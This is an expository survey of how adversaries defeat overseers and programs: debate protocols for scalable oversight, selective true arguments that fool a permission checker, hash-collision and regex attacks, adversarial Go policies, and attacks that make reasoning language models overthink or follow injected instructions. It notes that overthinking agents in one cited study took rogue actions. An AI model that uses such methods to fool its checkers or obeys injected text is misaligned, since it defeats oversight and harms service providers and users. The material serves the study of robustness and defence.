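If the argument is too long for Bob to check in full, the rules can instead require Alice to find an error in Bob's estimates. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob only gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They split that subclaim the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains points if Bob's probability was off in the direction she named, and loses points if it was off in the other direction.

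For the argument with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which is false either. If she picks any step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points 99 times in 100 and loses 0.99 points the other time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob wins without finding the false step.

However, Bob could give the same probabilities for an argument in which all 100 steps are true. An honest Alice could show that any one step is certain, but this would prove him wrong by only one percentage point. She therefore needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn. An argument is called ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of differing from what Alice says, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. When all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can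 add up to certainty that the conclusion is false. When the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims and two thirds of them are true, ρ is 4.

The guarantee for Bob holds on average over many questions, and his strategy can require a lot of computation. The paper's bound on that computation contains a factor of 2³ʳ when Alice splits a claim into r subclaims. With ten subclaims the factor is about a billion, so she can split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

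Four members of that team have since published a simpler method. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her view, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Even if Bob has read none of the papers, he has about a 26% chance of finding a false claim by checking one of the 66 at random. If she had listed only 50 papers, one mistake could reverse the majority, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, she would lose for relying on such a narrow margin.

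If every split has a ρ of at most 4 and there are five levels of subclaims, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim. About 3,000 runs would expose it 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each split, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method works for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

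Li and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. For the argument with 100 steps, the judge and an honest Bob together must check at least 90 steps to be right 95% of the time. So when a single error can overturn an argument, no general method of this kind can solve the obfuscated arguments problem without many checks. They leave open whether a method could do better by using what is known about how people judge, or by exploiting the limits on Alice's own computation.

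Chen and colleagues remove the second debater because they doubt that two AI systems would be equally capable and that one of them would be truthful. Their verifier questions a single prover and checks a random selection of the human judgements. This works if errors in a small share of those judgements would not change the conclusion. They suggest making arguments less sensitive to such errors by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

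The usefulness of these methods depends on how many important conclusions have sturdy arguments. Li and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that relies on many imprecise judgements and fails if one is wrong. That is reasonable when reviewing scientific papers, but one bad clause can ruin a contract, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. The claim that a file request is harmless is just as fragile, since one harmful assignment among 2⁶⁰ makes it false.

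### Choosing which true considerations to show

A stronger reasoner can also mislead a judge using only true statements. This is easiest when the judge relies on rough estimates that further information should correct. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study estimates that treat things as independent until someone points out a connection. Their main open problem is to find a general rule that accepts sound arguments of this kind and rejects spurious ones.

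The formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) shows how such an estimate works. Each bracket is true for three quarters of the eight assignments. If the brackets were independent, about 8 × (3/4)³ = 3.4 assignments would satisfy the formula. But the first two brackets are less likely to be true together than independence suggests, because one contains A and the other contains not A. Both are true for 1/2 of the assignments instead of 9/16, so the estimate should be multiplied by 8/9. The same applies to the other two pairs, and all three corrections together lower the estimate to 2.4, compared with the true number of 2.

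Other pairs raise the estimate. "A or B" and "A or C" are both true for 5/8 of the assignments, so the estimate should be multiplied by 10/9. Suppose the permission checker estimates that a long request has 0.1 harmful assignments on average, so it puts the probability of harm at no more than 10%. The request contains 20 pairs that should lower the estimate and 20 that should raise it.

| Pairs that the checker sees | Estimated number of harmful assignments |
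|---|---|
| None | 0.100 |
| The 20 that lower it | 0.009 |
| The 20 that raise it | 0.822 |
| All 40 | 0.078 |

An employee who points out only the pairs that lower the estimate gets his request below the company's 2% threshold. Every correction he proposes is valid, so the checker would find nothing wrong by examining them one at a time. The bias comes from how he selected them, as with the theorems that steered an agent's belief. The checker could protect itself by picking 20 pairs at random, which would typically give it about ten of each kind and an estimate of about 0.09. An opponent who pointed out the pairs the employee left out would also help, if he had enough computation to find them.

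People are vulnerable to this kind of selection too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge hears only one adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges made more mistakes with a single adviser than with two debaters. With human advisers, many of the mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

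This supports having an opponent, but *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the encouraging results on debate come from experiments in which the judge couldn't read the source material. A debater can help such a judge by quoting a passage that the other debater left out. If the judge has all the material but can't follow the reasoning, a liar who argues more convincingly may still win.

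### Refusing to be moved by arguments

When nobody argues the other side, a judge can decide in advance to ignore arguments that he can't assess. Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay that he reposted in 2019. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox historians, whose theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander decided that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and would accept what professors of archaeology believed.

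He justifies the policy with Bayes' rule. Suppose 1% of unorthodox theories are true, and a reader finds the case for a true one convincing 90% of the time. If the reader finds the case for a false one convincing only 10% of the time, a convincing case raises the probability that a theory is true to about 8%. But if false theories are also convincing 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%, and the reader may as well not listen. How convincing false theories are depends partly on who presents them, so a persuasive argument may be good evidence in a textbook but worthless from a salesman.

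Alexander applies the policy only to subjects he knows little about and in which misleading arguments are common. He thinks people who are easier to out-argue should use it more widely, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. The policy is in effect a restrictive default for beliefs, and it has the same disadvantage as the permission checker's default, because it also rejects true conclusions whose supporting arguments are hard to follow. It rejects sturdy arguments that the listener can't tell from fragile ones, whereas the debate methods of Li and colleagues reject only the fragile ones.

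A person who follows it also keeps whatever beliefs he started with. Alexander notes that in some communities "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds strange. Deferring to experts helps only if the experts are better at assessing arguments. Some experts also have to take unfamiliar arguments seriously, or nobody would discover that an accepted belief is wrong. Alexander approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them, but their patients wait longer for new treatments that work.

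An adversary can also exploit the policy. For example, the manufacturer of a harmful product can keep selling it without refuting his critics if he publishes so many clever arguments on both sides that his customers stop trusting any argument about it.

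## Attacks on ordinary software and game-playing programs

An adversary can often defeat a program without a clever argument or a hard problem. Much everyday software can run out of time on easy problems because its programmers chose a method that is fast only on typical inputs. The permission checker, by contrast, runs out of time because nobody knows a method for SAT that is fast on every input. Other programs always answer on time but rely on a heuristic, and an adversary can search for inputs on which the heuristic is wrong.

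### Keys that land in one bucket

Many programs store items in a hash table so that they can find them quickly. The program computes a number from each item's key, such as a name or a web address, and puts the item in the bucket with that number. To find the item again, it recomputes the number and searches only that bucket. When it adds an item, it usually compares the new key with every key already in the bucket, to avoid storing the same one twice. If the keys spread out over enough buckets, each addition takes a comparison or two. If all n keys land in one bucket, the second key takes one comparison, the third takes two, and so on, for a total of about n²/2, or about 5 billion comparisons for 100,000 keys.

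Random keys practically never do this, so programmers had little reason to worry about it. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how easily an attacker can arrange it. The Perl programming language used a function that reads a key one character at a time and updates a running number. In half an hour on an ordinary computer, they found 46 eight-letter strings that return this number to its starting value of zero. Any three of these strings in a row also give zero, which yields 46³, or about 97,000, colliding 24-letter keys with no further searching.

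Perl took almost two hours to store about 90,000 of these keys. As a control, Crosby and Wallach gave the same keys to a version of Perl with a different hash function, which stored them in under two seconds.

They also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. Bro normally handled about 1,200 packets a second on their machine, but only 24 when the packets collided in its hash table. A stream of colliding packets at 16 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem, made it miss 71% of the traffic. Bro only observes the network, so the packets it misses still reach their destination, and an intruder could send the real attack among them.

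Colliding inputs harmed other programs much less. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took 14.6 minutes instead of 10.6 to process about 143,000 colliding addresses. Some programs limit how many items an outsider can make them store, and a few hundred colliding keys have little effect.

### Secret random hashing

A more complicated hash function doesn't solve the problem if everyone can compute it. Crosby and Wallach tried MD5, which cryptographers designed to make collisions hard to find. But a hash table has to reduce MD5's long output to one of a much smaller number of buckets. By trial and error, Crosby and Wallach could find about five keys a second that fell into a chosen bucket out of 512,000.

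The repair they recommend is universal hashing, which Larry Carter and Mark Wegman introduced in 1979. The program picks its hash function at random when it starts and keeps the choice secret. Suppose each key consists of two numbers, x and y, both smaller than a prime p. The program picks secret random numbers a, b and c below p, and puts the key in bucket

(a × x + b × y + c) mod p,

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. Take two keys with different values of x. Whatever b is, exactly one of the p possible values of a puts them in the same bucket, so they collide with probability 1/p. If the keys differ only in y, the same argument works with b in place of a.

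With p = 100,003, an adversary who submits 100,000 keys creates about 5 billion pairs, but on average only about 50,000 of them collide, so the program makes about 50,000 comparisons instead of 5 billion. This holds for any keys he picks, however much computing power he has, as long as he doesn't know a and b when he picks them. Similarly, the forecaster who draws her forecasts at random needs the weather to be settled before anyone sees the draw. An adversary who could infer a and b, perhaps by timing the program's responses, could make keys collide again.

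The protection takes little extra computation. In one of Crosby and Wallach's tests on data too large for the processor's fast memory, a universal hash function processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the crudest function they tried.

### Patterns that backtrack

Programs often search text for patterns, such as a number followed by a currency sign. Many pattern-matching engines use backtracking, which means they try one way of fitting the text to the pattern and, if it fails, try another. Suppose the pattern is "one or more groups, each of one or more a's, followed by a b", and the text is 30 a's with no b. A new group may or may not begin at each of the 29 gaps between letters, so there are 2²⁹, or about 537 million, ways to divide the a's into groups. A simple backtracking engine tries them all before reporting that there is no match, and each further "a" doubles the work.

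Much slower growth in the number of steps can also cause failures. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is Cloudflare's own account of a failure of its service, which relays and filters traffic for many websites. An engineer added a firewall rule whose pattern contained, in effect, "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The engine can divide the text between the first two "anythings" in many ways. It takes 23 steps to match this simplified pattern to "x=x" and 555 steps if 20 x's follow the equals sign. If the text is 20 x's with no equals sign, it takes 4,067 steps to find that nothing matches.

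Within seconds, the rule was running on Cloudflare's machines around the world. It used up their processing capacity, and visitors to sites that used Cloudflare got error pages for 27 minutes. At one point Cloudflare's traffic had fallen by 80%.

Ordinary web requests caused the failure, though staff first suspected an attack. The company had tested the rule on a huge collection of requests to see whether it blocked the right ones, but the tests didn't measure processor use, and they took no longer than usual. Some weeks earlier, an engineer had accidentally removed a safeguard against patterns that use too much processor time.

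Cloudflare restored the safeguard and planned to switch to an engine with a guaranteed running time. The method behind such engines goes back to a 1968 paper by Ken Thompson. The engine reads the text once and keeps a list of all the places in the pattern it could have reached, instead of trying one route through the pattern at a time. Many routes lead to the same place, but the engine lists each place only once because what can match next depends only on the place. For the groups of a's, the list never has more than a few entries, and the engine needs about 30 updates instead of half a billion attempts. For any fixed pattern, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

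Both repairs depend on the underlying problem being easy. Some methods for storing keys and matching simple patterns are fast on every input, at least on average over the program's own random choices, so a programmer can replace a vulnerable method without changing any answers. The owner of the permission checker has no such replacement for the checker's SAT solver.

### The horizon effect

A hash table under attack still finds the right item but takes longer. By contrast, a chess program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead answers on time but may choose a terrible move. The computer scientist and chess player Hans Berliner named one cause the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). When the search reaches its depth limit, the program scores the position mainly by counting pieces. Anything the score doesn't reflect has no influence on the program's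 choice.

Counting pieces halfway through an exchange gives a misleading score, so programmers already had their programs follow all captures to the end before scoring. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, shows why this isn't enough. In his example, a program playing White searches three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program's search finds that if White retreats the bishop, Black advances a pawn and the bishop is lost.

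But suppose White first offers a pawn, Black takes it, and then the bishop retreats, which uses up the three moves. The pawn advance that traps the bishop isn't a capture, so the program doesn't consider it and scores the bishop as safe. The program therefore gives up a pawn to save a bishop it will lose anyway. On its next turn the search reaches the threat again, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to push the loss back over the horizon. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one.

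Some programs searched two moves further along the line they rated best, to check that its advantage lasted. Berliner pointed out that this exposes only threats that take one move to carry out. He concluded that extending the search horizon could not solve the problem.

People soon learned to exploit the horizon effect. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his 1983 magazine article, describes a position in which the computer's knight was stuck in a corner and his king could take it. If he had taken it, the computer's king would have supported its pawns and they would have won the game. He moved his king one square away instead. The computer could now postpone the loss of the knight beyond its search depth by giving up a pawn, and it did. Two moves later it gave up another, and the game was a draw. Friedel chose that square because, if his king had stayed next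 to the knight, the computer would have found that it could not save the knight, ignored it and won.

Faster machines have made such tricks much harder. Friedel tried another of his old positions on a modern engine, which won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move. An adversary now needs a more distant threat, or one that the program misjudges even when it is close.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

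In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It also searches ahead, up to a set number of "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines for each move.

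Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a randomly initialised network, played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect its internal numbers. It first played weak early versions of KataGo, because a program that always loses learns little, and faced stronger versions as it improved.

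The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

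This second adversary, which they call the cyclic adversary, also beat the original KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many. That win rate comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 14 percentage points either way. Ten million visits also take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so this defence is impractical for most users.

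The adversary trained against KataGo loses to amateur Go players. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and nearly all of it went into finding and exploiting KataGo's mistakes. Gutfreund and colleagues' attack on SAT solvers similarly runs the solver to find out where it fails.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can still give itself a high chance of winning many moves after its position is beyond saving.

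One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without any computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. The researchers needed a copy of KataGo and a lot of computation to find the weakness, but a person who has learned the method can exploit it without either.

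### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others, after KataGo had practised for longer. A new adversary that builds larger rings won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another adversary used an unrelated trick to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back.

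The second defence that Tseng and colleagues tried made attacks harder but did not stop them. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the final KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

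The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small patches of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might make it fail to recognise large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players, but an adversary using the ring attack still won 78% of games against it. They suspect that the weakness comes from learning by self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to handle such rings.

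A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, compares the newer attacks to the horizon effect because they seem to delay the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect. This is consistent with KataGo's late changes in evaluation, although nobody has shown that the network fails for this reason. Many of the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones. A person who has understood one ring attack can handle the variants just as easily, but KataGo seems to learn each kind largely separately.

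Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. They suggest that a faster way of finding attacks might let KataGo practise against enough of them to become safe. KataGo's developers were still releasing new versions in 2025, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no published test in which a top Go program withstands newly trained adversaries.

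### Slow programs and confident mistakes

The Go attacks are harder to defend against than the hash-table attacks, partly because nobody can say exactly which positions KataGo misjudges. Crosby and Wallach knew what a hash table should do and could prove a bound that covers every set of keys. No program can compute perfect play in Go, so KataGo's developers have no exact method to replace its network. They can only train it on mistakes that somebody has found, and a new adversary can look for others.

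It is also easier to notice that a correct method has run out of computation than that an estimate is wrong. Cloudflare's first alarm went off three minutes after the faulty rule went live, and the machines' processors were almost fully occupied. A program that reaches its time limit can detect that it hasn't finished, so it can abstain or request help. When KataGo falls for a ring attack, its search finishes normally and it estimates that it is winning, so a rule to search longer when uncertain would not take effect.

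Extra computing power is a weak remedy for both problems. A machine 100 times as fast can store only ten times as many colliding keys in the same time, because the work grows with the square of the number of keys. Extra search helps KataGo when it reaches far enough to reveal the capture, but the adversary can train against a KataGo that searches more.

A time limit can turn a slowdown into a wrong decision. Packets that Bro misses go through unexamined, and the permission checker by default allows requests it hasn't settled. Dan Bernstein handled this danger more safely in a program that stores the network addresses of websites. If the program compares 100 keys in a bucket without finding the one it needs, it stops searching and treats the address as not stored. It then queries another server, which takes longer but doesn't send anyone to the wrong site.

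## Attacks on language models that reason at length

Bernstein's program stops after 100 keys because he wrote that limit into its code. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, mostly sets the length of its own reasoning. An attacker can try to make it reason until it runs out of budget, like a program whose keys all collide, or finish normally with a wrong answer, like KataGo. Researchers have tested both kinds of attack in the laboratory, on models they ran themselves or paid to use.

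### How a reasoning model spends its budget

A language model writes one token at a time and can end the text by choosing a special end token. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the length of the model's output as the smallest of three numbers: the length at which the model would stop by itself, the service's cap on output, and the space the prompt leaves in the context window, the total amount of text the model can handle at once.

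Suppose a model has a context window of 100,000 tokens and the service caps its output at 32,000. The cap doesn't affect a response that would end by itself after 5,000 tokens. If an attacker's short prompt would keep the model writing for 80,000 tokens, the cap stops it at 32,000, possibly before it has given an answer. The cap is a timeout measured in tokens, so whoever relies on the model needs a default for the questions it leaves unanswered.

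The provider's costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, but faster for very long outputs, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Writing 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons, and writing 20,000 takes about 200 million. The number of comparisons needed to insert colliding keys into a hash table grows the same way.

The agent that stopped after four seconds compared the expected gain from another second with the time it would use. A reasoning model normally doesn't make this comparison, and instead learns when to stop through training. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Inducing Overthink* that models learn to go over a question several times because this helps them earn rewards.

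### Whether effort follows difficulty

Reasoning models generally write more when questions are harder. As a baseline for their attack, Liu and colleagues counted the tokens that ten models wrote in response to ordinary questions. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), SimpleBench (everyday puzzles with a catch), and AIME (problems from an American mathematics competition for school students).

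| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 |
| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 4,267 | 11,926 |

The low numbers for SimpleQA make sense, since thinking for longer rarely supplies a fact the model never learned. But the models adjust their effort by very different amounts. Claude 4.5 wrote 24 times as much for a competition problem as for a factual question, while GPT-5 wrote less than twice as much. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 also took longer on hard cases than on easy ones in Barazandeh and colleagues' task with laboratory samples.

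These are averages over sets of questions, and the effort a model spends on a single question can be far from what that question needs. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models wrote long, repetitive chains of reasoning for questions as easy as 2 + 3.

Questions without an answer cause more trouble. Suppose a problem asks how many apples are left but doesn't give the number at the start. A sensible reasoner would decline to answer and point out what is missing, which takes a sentence or two. In 2025, Fan and co-authors made a set of such problems by removing necessary information from ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions and found that, on school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 343 tokens for the originals and 3,093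 for the versions with missing information.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on school problems, averaging 409 tokens for the incomplete versions and 530 for the originals. But on competition problems, its average rose from 2,889 tokens for the originals to 8,043 for the incomplete versions. Perhaps it detects a gap in a short problem but treats the same kind of gap in a long one as difficulty. A model has to estimate a question's difficulty from the question itself, so whoever writes the question can make more reasoning seem useful.

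### Attacks that prolong reasoning

Zhang and colleagues sort attacks that prolong a model's output by the kind of text the model produces. In "overthinking", the text still concerns the task and the model is still on course to stop, but it adds checks and elaboration that are mostly unnecessary. In "unbounded drift", the model loses track of the task or fails to stop, and may repeat a passage until it reaches the cap on output length. One can develop into the other. Overthinking is harder to detect because the output looks like a normal attempt at a difficult problem.

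ReasoningBomb, published in February 2026, is an attack meant to cause overthinking. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models think for a long time. The attack was designed for services that charge a flat monthly fee and limit the number of requests rather than the number of tokens. On such a service, the attacker pays no more for a request that takes 20,000 tokens than for one that takes 200, and the provider pays for the extra tokens.

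Searching for inputs that make a model reason at length is slow, because the obvious way to test a puzzle is to wait for the model to finish responding. Across seven prompts of increasing strength, the wait grew from 23 seconds to 191. Liu and colleagues avoided this wait by training a small program to predict how long an open model would reason about a prompt. Given two new prompts, the program picked the one with the longer response 71% of the time, and it did about as well for a different model. The open model only has to read the prompt for each prediction, not write a response, so testing a strong puzzle takes no longer than testing a weak one.

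The most effective version used prompts of up to 256 tokens. On average, the ten models wrote 18,759 tokens in response. Claude 4.5 wrote 24,701, Gemini 3 wrote 21,646 and GPT-5 wrote 6,783. Some of the open models came close to the cap of about 32,000 tokens, so they might have written more without it.

The size of this effect depends on the baseline. The paper's claim of six to seven times as many tokens as "benign" requests is based on SimpleQA and SimpleBench. Compared with AIME problems, the increase is only 57%. Puzzles from the attacker's model without reinforcement learning already drew 12,201 tokens, so the training added about 54%. On GPT-5, an older attack that hides decoy problems in a long text the model retrieves drew 11,301 tokens, more than any version of ReasoningBomb.

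*Inducing Overthink* (May 2026) uses a genetic search to damage the logic of ordinary maths problems. The search splits each problem into its premises and question, then removes premises, adds irrelevant ones or swaps parts between problems. It keeps the versions that produce the longest reasoning with the most signs of hesitation, and repeats the process for five generations of ten problems. This takes about 60 queries to the victim model.

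Wang and colleagues tested four reasoning models. On competition problems from a collection called MATH, the average numbers of tokens were:

| Model | Original problems | Missing premises | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 |
| o3 | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 |

The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response to a damaged problem with its longest response to an original one. For the other three models, average response length on MATH rose about fourfold. The search produced responses 1.4 to 2 times as long as those produced by simply removing premises. Part of that gain may be luck, because the last generation consists largely of problems that the search had already selected for their long responses.

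An attacker doesn't need to query the model they want to slow down. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on a small open model, Qwen3-14B, and gave the resulting problems to the four larger models, average output on simple word problems still grew by a factor of 2.3 to 8.1.

The employee needed a formula that was hard to solve to make a SAT solver time out, but he can use up a reasoning model's budget with a problem that has no solution, as long as the model doesn't notice that it should give up. Nothing in complexity theory implies that a model should need 8,000 tokens to notice a missing premise, so better training could in principle remove this weakness without solving any hard problem.

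### Defences against prolonged reasoning

Filters can catch crude attacks. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on attacks against the open model Qwen3-32B. A detector that examined only the prompt caught every example of two older attacks, one using meaningless strings and the other using prompts of about 5,000 tokens. It caught only 0.2% of the ReasoningBomb prompts. Adding a detector for suspicious output raised this to 1.6%, barely above the 1.1% of AIME math problems that the same combination wrongly flagged.

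Liu and colleagues simulated a service with a cap of 32,000 tokens on which one request in ten was malicious. The malicious requests took 64% of the computing time, and the service handled about half as many ordinary requests. Each malicious request must therefore have used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one, which assumes that ordinary users ask easy questions, such as factual ones. If their requests were as demanding as AIME problems, the same attack would take only about 15% of the computing time.

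A lower cap limits the provider's losses whatever the attacker sends, but it also affects honest users. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 3 would run out of tokens on a typical AIME problem. If the company used a reasoning model with a permissive default as its permission checker, a lower cap would also help the employee get a harmful request approved by attaching a long puzzle.

Charging by the token makes the attacker pay for his own requests. This doesn't help when he writes only part of the input, such as a web page that somebody else's model reads, because the owner of that model then pays for the extra reasoning.

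Zhang and colleagues describe other methods for shortening reasoning, including training that rewards brevity, rules that stop the reasoning once the model is confident, and systems that give harder questions a larger budget. They point out that most of this work tries to save computation on ordinary requests, and only a small part of it considers an adversary. Systems that assign budgets by difficulty would give more computation to a question that looks hard, which is what the attacker wants.

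Zhang and colleagues also find that studies are hard to compare because they use different measures and assumptions. They single out agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other programs, as poorly understood. An agent can use a lot of computation over many small steps while its final answer looks normal, so a cap on each response wouldn't limit the total.

### Attacks that change the answer

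A company could accept slow answers if long reasoning made them more reliable. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which several generations of models have since replaced. They could set how much the models reasoned, and gave them no special training against the attacks.

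In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt, where the attacker could write anything. He tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. He succeeded more often when the researchers gave him more resources, for example by letting him include more examples of wrong answers or make more attempts. But for a given amount of resources, his success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

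The researchers found the same pattern when the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained hostile instructions. The pattern also held, to some extent, against human attackers. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. They needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and about 23 at the highest. When the researchers tried each successful prompt on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The rates for the top three levels were between 19% and 21%, too close to distinguish with 80 prompts at each level.

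Extra reasoning didn't always help. When the attacker tried to make the model output the correct answer multiplied by 7, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions. Extra reasoning also did little against attackers who rephrased forbidden requests as innocent-looking ones, and who succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, because information about avoiding detection online, for example, has both harmful and harmless uses. More computation can't determine whether a request breaks a rule if the rule itself doesn't settle the question.

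An attacker can also use what the paper calls a "think less" attack, in which part of the prompt persuades the model to reason only briefly, making it easier to mislead. The attack worked well against o1-mini but much less well against o1-preview. A service can detect it by looking for unusually short reasoning.

### When long reasoning goes with failure

Zaremba and colleagues also found that, at every level of reasoning they requested except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most actual reasoning than in cases with a median amount. They call this "nerd sniping", after the idea of distracting a clever person with an irresistible problem. They think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause this deliberately. Their automated attacker sometimes found such distractions by itself.

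This result is compatible with a benefit from extra reasoning. The researchers chose the requested level of reasoning, so the fall in successful attacks at higher levels is good evidence that extra reasoning helped. Within a level, however, the model determined the length, and a confusing attack might both prolong the reasoning and introduce errors.

For example, suppose that one attack in ten is confusing and always produces the longest reasoning. At a low level of reasoning, confusing attacks succeed 40% of the time and plain ones 4%. At a high level, the rates are 10% and 1%. Extra reasoning reduces the overall success rate from 7.6% to 1.9%, yet at both levels the attacks that produce the longest reasoning succeed ten times as often as the others. This would be true even if thinking for too long never caused the model to fail.

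Later studies give some support to the idea that misdirected reasoning does harm. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that inserting irrelevant problems into prompts made models less accurate on their real tasks, according to Han, Wu and Chen's *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026). Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 study of software engineering by Cuadron and co-authors, in which models that overthought tended to imagine what a program would do instead of running it. Some got stuck, some took rogue actions and some gave up too early.

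There is also newer evidence that reasoning helps. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, did far better on Barazandeh and colleagues' hard cases than two smaller models that answered without reasoning. But nobody designed those cases to distract a model that reasons. Together, the studies suggest that extra reasoning helps a model that works on the right question, and that an attacker gains most by giving it a different question to work on.

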